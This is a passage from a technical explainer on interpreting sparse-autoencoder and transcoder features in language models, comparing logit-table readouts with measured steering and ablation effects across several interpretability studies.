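*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) compared the direct and total effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model on the logit of the model's top answer. It used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. Removing an early layer had a large total effect, although early layers had almost no direct effect. In many other cases the direct effect was larger, because later layers partly made up for the loss. The experiment removed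 whole attention and MLP layers, so it doesn't show how often the two effects differ for single SAE features, but the total effect it measured is also what a feature's logit table omits.

### Judging a top value against chance

Some token has to be at the top of every table, even for a direction that means nothing. If $d$ is a random direction of length one in a space with $D$ dimensions, its logit weight for token $v$ is approximately normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation

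$$s_v = \frac{\lVert u_v \rVert}{\sqrt{D}}$$

If all columns $u_v$ have similar lengths, the whole logit-weight histogram is a bell curve. The number of tokens that chance places more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean is then $V(1-\Phi(z))$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For about 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, it gives these values:

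| Standard deviations above the mean | Tokens expected above it | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 9.3 | practically 100% |
| 4.4 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

For a random direction, the highest token weight should therefore be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth-highest about 3.8. The tenth weight would be around 86% of the highest, so chance alone would produce a flat list.

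Feature 37828 fits this pattern. Its ten highest weights all round to 0.07, so the tenth is at least 87% of the highest. In the table for Gemma's "dashboard" feature, the tenth weight is only 52% of the highest. If we assume that the most negative weight in the Gemma table, −0.36, is about as far from zero as chance would put it, then the top weight of 2.17 is more than 25 standard deviations above the mean.

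The Llama feature's top weight of 0.07 would not have settled this alone, because the size of a weight depends on the lengths of the unembedding columns, which differ between models. The weight has to be compared with the spread of the same feature's histogram. The Qwen feature's top weight is four times as large, but its lowest weight, −0.28, is almost as far from zero as its highest. Its top token is slightly separated from the others. If the tenth token, at 0.23, is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, the first is about 5 above it. Roughly 4% of random directions would have a top token that high by chance, so about 7,000 of this transcoder's 163,840 features would pass a threshold of 5 standard deviations even if all their directions were random. About 24 would pass a threshold of 6.

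The bell curve is only a first approximation, because a token whose unembedding column is twice as long as usual has twice the standard deviation and is much more likely to reach the top of the list. A better baseline is to draw a thousand random directions, compute their logit weights with the real unembedding, and record the highest weight for each. The resulting lists also show how often a random direction has an apparent theme, which can happen because related words have similar columns.

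A table at chance level doesn't prove that the direct effect is meaningless. For example, the GPT-2 feature that promotes thousands of tokens without a leading space hardly depends on its top ten tokens for its effect. A kurtosis well above 3, the value for a normal distribution, would show that a few tokens stand out more than chance allows. It would miss a broad division of the vocabulary, so checking for one requires looking at the histogram.

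Chance explains the left side of the table for feature 37828 better than the right. If 0.07 is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, one standard deviation is about 0.016, so the lowest weight, −0.13, is about eight standard deviations below the mean. No token should be that far below the mean by chance if the columns have similar lengths. This suggests that the byte fragments have something in common, though it may have nothing to do with guidance.

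### Rarely trained tokens

Many models have tokens that hardly ever appeared in their training data. Developers usually build the tokeniser separately, often from different text, so it can contain strings that are rare in the model's training data. It also builds long tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces, even if they almost never occur alone. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) attributes many partial characters in tokenisers to such merges.

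The output columns of these tokens tend to point in similar directions. At each training step, the gradient of the loss changes the column of token $v$ by

$$\Delta u_v = -\eta\,\big(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v \text{ comes next}]\big)\,h$$

where $h$ is the final residual stream vector after normalisation, $p_v$ is the token's predicted probability and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A token that never comes next only ever moves away from $h$. Over many steps, all such tokens move away from the model's average output vector, whatever text they contain. Land and Bartolo point out that the shared direction lets the model give all of them very low logits at once.

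Even a slight alignment with this direction is enough to fill a feature's list with rarely trained tokens. Suppose 500 such tokens have columns of length 1.3, all pointing away from the average output vector. A feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of 0.1 with that average vector then has a weight of −0.13 for all 500, and they fill its list of suppressed tokens. With a cosine of −0.1, they would fill the list of promoted tokens. In both cases, a reader could learn nothing about the feature from the individual tokens.

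Land and Bartolo examined the 2,540 tokens in Llama 3 70B whose weights looked least trained. Llama 3 70B is an earlier model in the series, with 128,256 tokens and separate input and output matrices. They asked the model to repeat each one, and for 462 of them it never gave the token a probability of 1% or more. They left partial characters out of this test, so it doesn't show whether the byte fragments under feature 37828 are rarely trained. A direct check would be to measure the cosine between each fragment's output column and the average column of tokens known to be unused. Dashboard software could use the same measure to leave rarely trained tokens out of its lists.

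The table might still be unreadable without them. The next ten tokens could also be at chance level, or their weights could be interference, which can also reach the top of a table, as it does in the one-layer models.

### Features that work through later layers

A feature in the middle of a model can be important without having any readable direct effect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in an 18-layer model, which completes the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" contribute to this token mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, which promote an A in the right position, then "DA" and finally "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features, the later "DA" features changed too.

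There is no reason to expect "DAG" in the logit table for one of the "Analytics" features, because the same feature has to be useful in sentences about web traffic or finance, where a different word comes next. Ameisen and colleagues note that lists of promoted tokens are typically more meaningful for features in later layers. Feature 37828 has 29 layers after it, and a feature for how-to requests could plausibly affect many aspects of an answer without favouring any one word.

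A representation can also change direction from layer to layer. The vector that feature 37828 adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the table still shows its direct effect. But later layers can write the same information in a new direction, and the unembedding may be able to use only that later version. Even if each layer's version of a feature had a cosine of 0.97 with the previous one, and the changes were unrelated, the cosine between the first and last versions after 29 layers would be $0.97^{29} \approx 0.41$. With a cosine of 0.9 per layer, it would be 0.05.

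In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues report that many features pass through from the previous layer, while others combine earlier features or become more specialised. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the residual stream of every layer at once. If features kept their directions, the same dictionary entry should stay active from one layer to the next. They found that for a single token, an entry was often active at only one layer, and that this layer could vary between tokens.

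Part of that result may come from the SAE, which was a TopK dictionary with 32 active features per vector. A feature can drop out of the top 32 because others have become larger, even if its direction hasn't changed. Lawson and colleagues also found more features active across several layers in larger models, where neighbouring layers are more similar. Their main experiments used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so directions may be more stable in a 70-billion-parameter model. But stability between neighbouring layers doesn't guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning from layer 50 to the unembedding.

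### Measuring the effect on real text

Ablation avoids the problem of changing directions because it uses the model's later layers. One could ablate feature 37828 in texts where it fires, average the change in each token's probability at the position where it fires and at later positions, and sort the tokens by total effect to get a new list.

The model has to run again for each text and each feature. Testing the 163,840 features in the Qwen transcoder on 100 texts each would take about 16 million runs, plus the original runs for comparison, but a logit table needs only one matrix multiplication for the whole dictionary. The new list also depends on the texts, since a feature may promote a word in one context and suppress it in another.

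Ablation can greatly underestimate a feature's effect because later layers compensate for what was removed. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost when a layer was removed. If the same figure applied to a feature that contributes 3 to a logit, ablation would measure a drop of only 0.9. Some of the compensation comes from other attention heads taking over. Some comes from MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit, and lower it less when the attention layer that promotes it is missing.

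Steering can reveal effects that appear many tokens later, such as a numbered list or a change of tone. But it requires generating text for each feature, and a large increase in the feature's activation can push the residual stream outside its normal range, so the result may not reflect what the feature does in ordinary text.

### Lenses that account for later layers

Replacing the later layers with one matrix takes less compute. The logit lens leaves these layers out, which is the same as assuming that they add zero. Their average output isn't zero, however, so the unembedding receives an input it was never trained on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured the resulting bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing the lens's average token probabilities with the model's own. For most layers, the difference was about 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, two finished models,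 Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B, differed by 0.0068 bits.

The paper's solution in 2023 was the tuned lens, which multiplies the vector from layer $\ell$ by a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a learned offset before applying the ordinary unembedding. Training adjusts these so that the lens's predictions match the model's final ones. For a single feature, the offset drops out, because it is the same with and without the feature, and the logit weight becomes

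$$w^{\text{tuned}}_{i,v} = u_v \cdot (A_\ell\, d_i)$$

Each layer has its own matrix and offset. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total. After training, producing the tables takes about as much compute as before.

The matrix learns which vectors predict the final output, but a feature can predict a word without causing it. Suppose one feature fires on every question about cooking, and a second feature that fires at the same time makes the model write "oven". The tuned lens could give "oven" a high weight for both. Tuned lens matrices also don't remove all differences between layers. When Lawson and colleagues applied them before training their SAEs, the pattern of single-layer activity remained much the same.

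*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series, offers a readout based on cause and effect. Its Jacobian lens uses gradients, which measure how much the final vector $h_{\text{final}}$ would change if the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changed slightly. It averages them over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ in each and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

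$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Applying this to a feature gives a logit weight of $u_v \cdot (J_\ell\, d_i)$. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit table.

In the "banana" example, the gradient per unit of activation is $0.02 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.38$ while the later neuron is active, and multiplying it by the activation of 5 gives the correct total effect of −1.9. If the neuron is active in only one context in ten, the average gradient for the current position is $0.02 - 0.04 = -0.02$. The sign is now right, but the effect is nineteen times as strong in the contexts where the neuron is active. Opposite effects in different contexts could cancel completely in the average. A gradient also describes only small changes, so it leaves out the effect of a neuron that becomes active only when the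 feature fires strongly.

The main experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting. When it was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top token at several layers was "orange", although the model's next token completed the word. The lens can thus find words that the model could use later but isn't about to write. In the paper's tests on such hidden intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to show the output instead.

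In Sonnet 4.5, the lens's lists were mostly unreadable in the first third of the model and became meaningful after that. If other models are similar, layer 50 of 80 is deep enough for the lens to help, but layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 4B is too early. The basic method also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and "guidance on how to" may not be one of them. In the paper, only a small fraction of SAE features had decoder directions aligned with the lens's token directions, and most of the rest were low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. For those features, the lens's list would probably be unreadable too.

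### Weights to later features

A list of later features can describe a feature that has no suitable tokens. In *Circuit Tracing*, the basic connection between feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ is a virtual weight, the product of one's decoder direction and the other's encoder row $e_j$:

$$V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$$

In the paper's cross-layer transcoders, a feature can write to several layers, so $d_i$ is the sum of the directions it writes before layer $j$. Virtual weights are calculated in the same way as logit weights, with an encoder row in place of an unembedding column. They are therefore prone to the same interference, and two features that never fire together can still have a large virtual weight.

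For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues corrected for this by using the activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ on real text:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It sets the connection between features that never fire together to zero. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest remaining connections made sense. But it can also rank a tiny weight at the top just because two features often fire together. It handles suppression poorly, because when one feature switches another off, the two are rarely active together.

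These weights leave out paths through attention heads and through other features. Attribution graphs include both kinds of path for a single prompt, but treat the attention pattern as fixed. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models that already have transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence along all paths in the graph was a significantly better predictor of the effect of ablating it than its direct connection to the output.

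Training dictionaries for the other layers takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million. An SAE at layer 50 supplies only one end of the connection, so to find out what feature 37828 does this way, a researcher would also need readable features in the layers after it.

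## Experiments that compare logit tables with measured effects

Examples such as the "primary" feature show that a logit table can be wrong, but not how often. Several research groups have tested the tables on hundreds or thousands of features by changing each feature's activation and recording how the output changes. Their results suggest that the tables describe effects better in late layers than in early ones. The groups define an effect differently, so their scores can't be compared directly.

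### Descriptions from texts, tables and measured changes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of evidence about a feature. GPT-4o mini wrote a short description of the feature from each kind of evidence.

The first method, MaxAct, uses texts on which the feature fires strongly. The second, VocabProj, uses a longer version of the logit table, with the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. The third, TokenChange, uses a list of measured logit changes. The researchers ran the model on 32 random snippets of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the feature fixed at a high activation. They averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions and kept the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking. This list includes the response of the later layers, so it approximates the feature's total effect,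 while the logit table gives only the direct effect.

Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's peak activation per sentence was higher on average in the first group. It failed if the feature activated on none of the ten sentences, so scores can fall far below 50%.

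In the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature set to four different strengths, which gave 12 texts. The researchers made two more sets of 12 by steering with random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets matched the feature's description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

The SAE features came from every layer of three models: 4,160 from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. For features in Gemma's residual stream, descriptions from the logit table passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for those from measured changes and 49.2% for those from activating texts. If the judge recognised some sets and guessed the rest, it recognised 35% with the logit table and 24% with the activating texts.

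The logit table's advantage does not hold for every dictionary. The table below gives pass rates in percent, most with 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±2 to 3 points. In the last column, GPT-4o mini received all three kinds of evidence.

| Dictionary | Test | Activating texts | Logit table | Measured changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
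| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |

In the first two dictionaries, the logit table was no better than activating texts at describing the output. In the third, no method did much better than guessing. Combining all three kinds of evidence helped consistently on the input test but less reliably on the output test.

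The measured list also did not clearly beat the logit table, even though it includes the effects of later layers. This may be partly because averaging over random snippets can cancel effects that depend on context. The scores are also averaged over all layers, which hides a trend. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from the logit table did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth.

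A feature's inputs and outputs can differ even when both are easy to describe. One feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers read the descriptions of 100 Gemma features whose activating texts and logit table had each passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the war feature. For another 23, the logit table gave a more general concept than the texts, and for 13 the descriptions had no clear relation. Because the sample excludes every feature with a failed description, it probably overstates how often the two descriptions agree.

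Readers can also use the logit table to choose texts to try on a feature that never fires in the dashboard's sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that were dead in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from their top and bottom tokens and their output-based descriptions. They got 62% of the residual stream features to fire, but only 9% of the MLP features. Most of the features that fired did so on a prompt with one token after the marker that opens a text. Each feature had about 1,600 chances to fire, so a single success is weak evidence that its table is accurate.

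### Input features and output features

The term "output feature" dates from 2024, when Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* for a feature whose effect on the output is easy to explain. Their example, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts on which it fires have no simple description.

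They measured this with an intervention score. An explainer model received prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers amplified the feature, and wrote an interpretation $z$. A second model then judged how much more likely that interpretation became after reading text generated with the intervention:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

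A strong enough intervention could make any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat one word. To prevent this, Paulo and colleagues adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's predictions by a fixed amount. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

At layer 32, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with a score for how well a description of the activating texts identifies the tokens on which the feature fires. Some features with poor descriptions of their inputs therefore had effects that were easy to describe. Intervention scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones. Random directions had uninterpretable effects even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to make an effect interpretable. The experiment showed why a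 description based only on activating texts could miss what a feature does, although it didn't involve logit tables.

Arad and colleagues made the logit table itself part of the definition. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly and $L$ is the list of 20, the input score is

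$$S_{in} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

A high score means that the table repeats the words the feature detects. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the strongest feature at that point. They then found the token from the list that ranked highest in the model's prediction. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

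$$S_{out} = P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

In practice, the rank hardly affects the output score. A token with a probability of at least 1% can't rank below 100th, and Gemma's vocabulary is so large that such a rank changes the score by less than 0.04%. The score is therefore close to the increase in probability of the best token on the list.

They computed both scores for 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, or 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low, so the typical table there neither repeated the input nor matched the effect of the intervention. Most features had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both.

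A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its table lists forms of "hair", and moderate steering produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering still makes the model write "school", but that word is not among the top tokens in its table. A near-zero output score can therefore mean that the feature has little effect or that the table lists the wrong tokens.

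A high output score doesn't guarantee that the table is accurate either, because one matching token out of 20 is enough. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature with "missions" at the top of its table makes the model write "statement", as in "mission statement". A feature at layer 13 has forms of "enter" at the top and makes the model write "into". Both features also have high input scores. Arad and colleagues checked this pattern using word counts from web text and found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur next to their top token, whatever their output scores. Such a feature seems to detect a word and help predict the next one.

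### The gain from selecting output features

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. They generated 50 texts per feature and counted words from the feature's list of 20. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features made no significant difference. The gain remained when they used only later layers, so it doesn't come entirely from discarding features from early layers.

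This test is partly circular because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A better test uses the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and AxBench, a benchmark that pairs features with written concepts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the researchers combined the three ratings.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
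|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as reported by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement is based on comparing the third row with the first. Much of that difference existed before selection, possibly because the new run used different instructions or the ratings vary between runs. Within the new run, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The higher averages also exclude concepts whose features failed the filter, while the score for prompting covers all concepts.

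The output score could still be a useful addition to a dashboard. Computing it took about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, or 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

### Tests from 2026

Several newer papers confirm the trend across layers. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), the logit table restates the input in shallow layers and matches the steering effect more closely in deep ones. In the middle layers, neither the activating texts nor the table reliably describes the effect.

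*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the ordinary logit lens strongly predicts where steering works. The result is for steering vectors, which researchers usually construct from examples of a concept, not for SAE features. The paper also predicts that SAE features should be most useful where the model represents a concept in a direction that isn't aligned with the output. A filter based on the logit table would tend to discard those features.

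Liu and Deng used ablation, which tests features at the activations they have in actual text. In each layer, they took 100 features with readable logit tables and paired each with one that failed their readability tests but had a decoder direction of similar length and fired on the same prompt. Removing a readable feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for the paired features.

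This is good evidence that readable tables often belong to features with a real effect on the listed token. However, some of the difference comes from how the features were selected. The readable features had to have logits concentrated on a few tokens, which should make their direct effect on the top token larger. The pairs also weren't matched on activation strength. Because the measure ignores the sign of the change, it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the token's score.

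Removing features can change a model's behaviour in the opposite direction from what their direct effects on the output suggest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model can detect that researchers have steered its activations towards a concept. The paper ranked transcoder features by their direct effect on the answer "Yes". Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect on how often the model detected the steering. Removing fewer than 200 of the features that directly suppressed "Yes" reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Judging by direct effects, the first removal should have reduced detection and the second increased it. The experiment covers one unusual task, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

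Measured effects also depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features for the same 474 tokens in two families of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each token, it counted the layers where the token's feature was causally important. The two families' counts differed by at most two for 93% of code and maths tokens but only 29% of function words such as "the". The paper suggests that several features can share a very common word, so the importance of any one of them depends on how the SAE splits the word among them. Ablating one such feature could have little effect even if its logit table is accurate.

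### What counts as a feature's effect

The experiments change features in different places and by different amounts:

| Experiment | Text | Change to the feature | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Prompts on which the feature fires | Increased to reach a fixed KL divergence | How well generated text supports the description |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Open-ended prompts | Two positive and two negative strengths, set by KL divergence | Whether a judge matches the text to the description |
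| Arad and colleagues | "In my experience," | Increased by ten times the strongest activation | Probability of the best token on the list |
| Liu and Deng | Prompts on which the feature fires | Set to zero | Change in the top token's logit |

A neutral prompt is convenient because the same text can be used for every feature, but a given feature may never fire on it. The war feature normally fires in business contexts, where "war" is likely to appear next to "trade" or "bidding". Adding the same direction after "I think" may produce sentences about armies instead.

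Fixing the KL divergence makes features comparable but hides how large their effects normally are. Researchers have to amplify a feature that usually changes the predictions very little until it changes them as much as any other feature. The result shows what kind of change the feature can cause, but not whether it matters in ordinary text. Negative strengths are even further from normal use, because an SAE feature's activation is never below zero.

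Very strong steering can also make a logit table look more accurate than it is. Suppose $r$ is everything else in the final residual stream vector, including the output of later layers, and the intervention adds a vector of length $a$ in the feature's direction $d$. If the normalisation's learned factors are merged into the unembedding columns $u_v$, the logits in a model like Gemma, before the final cap, are

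$$\ell_v = \sqrt{D}\;\frac{(r + a\,d)\cdot u_v}{\lVert r + a\,d \rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. Each later layer normalises its input, so its output doesn't keep growing with $a$. As $a$ increases, $r$ matters less and the logits approach $\sqrt{D}\,(d \cdot u_v)$. These are the feature's logit weights multiplied by a constant, so the model's ranking of the next tokens approaches the ranking in the logit table.

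Suppose $r$ has length 200 and is perpendicular to $d$. At an ordinary activation of 20, the feature accounts for 1% of the final vector's squared length. If the strongest feature has an activation of 50, a steering factor of 10 adds 500 along $d$, and the share rises to 86%. The later layers then have much less influence on the prediction than in ordinary text.

The "primary" feature hadn't reached this limit even with strong steering, since the model wrote "school" rather than "primary". Steering in a late layer leaves fewer layers afterward to change the result. Part of the rise in output scores with depth could therefore come from the size of the intervention. Repeating the test at each feature's typical activation, on texts where it fires, would show how much of the rise this explains.

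Ablation avoids this problem but can understate a feature's role when other features carry the same signal, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues for steering. If steering and ablation both support the logit table, the evidence is stronger than either result alone. If only strong steering supports it, the feature can promote the tokens it lists but may rarely do so.

### When the logit table becomes part of the label

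Some labels, apparently including the one for the "dashboard" feature, are based partly on the logit table. Neuronpedia documents a labelling method called "np_max-act-logits", an attempt to replicate the one Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. The labelling model receives 24 tokens of text around the feature's strongest activation, the token with that activation, and the ten tokens with the highest values in the logit table.

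The labelling model o3 based its label for feature 4202 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small at least partly on the logit table. It wrote that the top positive logits were "mostly photography terms" and concluded that the feature is about photo captions. The example text on Neuronpedia's page, about a man walking out of a branch of something, could well be a caption, so the label may be correct. However, the table isn't independent evidence for the label, because o3 used the table to write it.

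The label also depends on which model writes it. For feature 1 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech", although both used this method. The page shows the same example text for both labels, and it contains the phrase "non-consecutively included" in a description of a study. The first label seems to come from the word fragment and the second from the subject of the text.

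Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a similar combination by giving GPT-4o mini both the activating texts and the logit table. For Gemma's residual stream features, the pass rate on the input test rose from about 57% with texts alone to 67% with both. The table may help because it often includes the word the feature detects, especially in early layers. The combined prompt was also worded differently, which could account for some of the gain.

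Descriptions of the output improved less consistently. For the MLP features of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the logit table to the texts raised the input score from 56.4% to 62.1%, but the output score fell from 49.6% to 45.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. The table can therefore improve a label's description of when a feature fires without improving its description of what the feature does.

The researchers also wrote a separate description from each kind of evidence and joined the three. For the same Llama features, this gave the best output score, 55.5%, but the input score fell to 39.1%. Separate descriptions also let dashboard readers see which part comes from the logit table.

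An unreadable table may do little damage to a combined label, as "guidance on how to" for feature 37828 suggests. A table with a clear but misleading theme is more likely to distort it. For example, a labelling model given the Arabic tokens from the table of the one-layer model's French feature could easily write "Arabic text". Readers need a label based only on activations to check such a table, like the explanations in Anthropic's 74% test.
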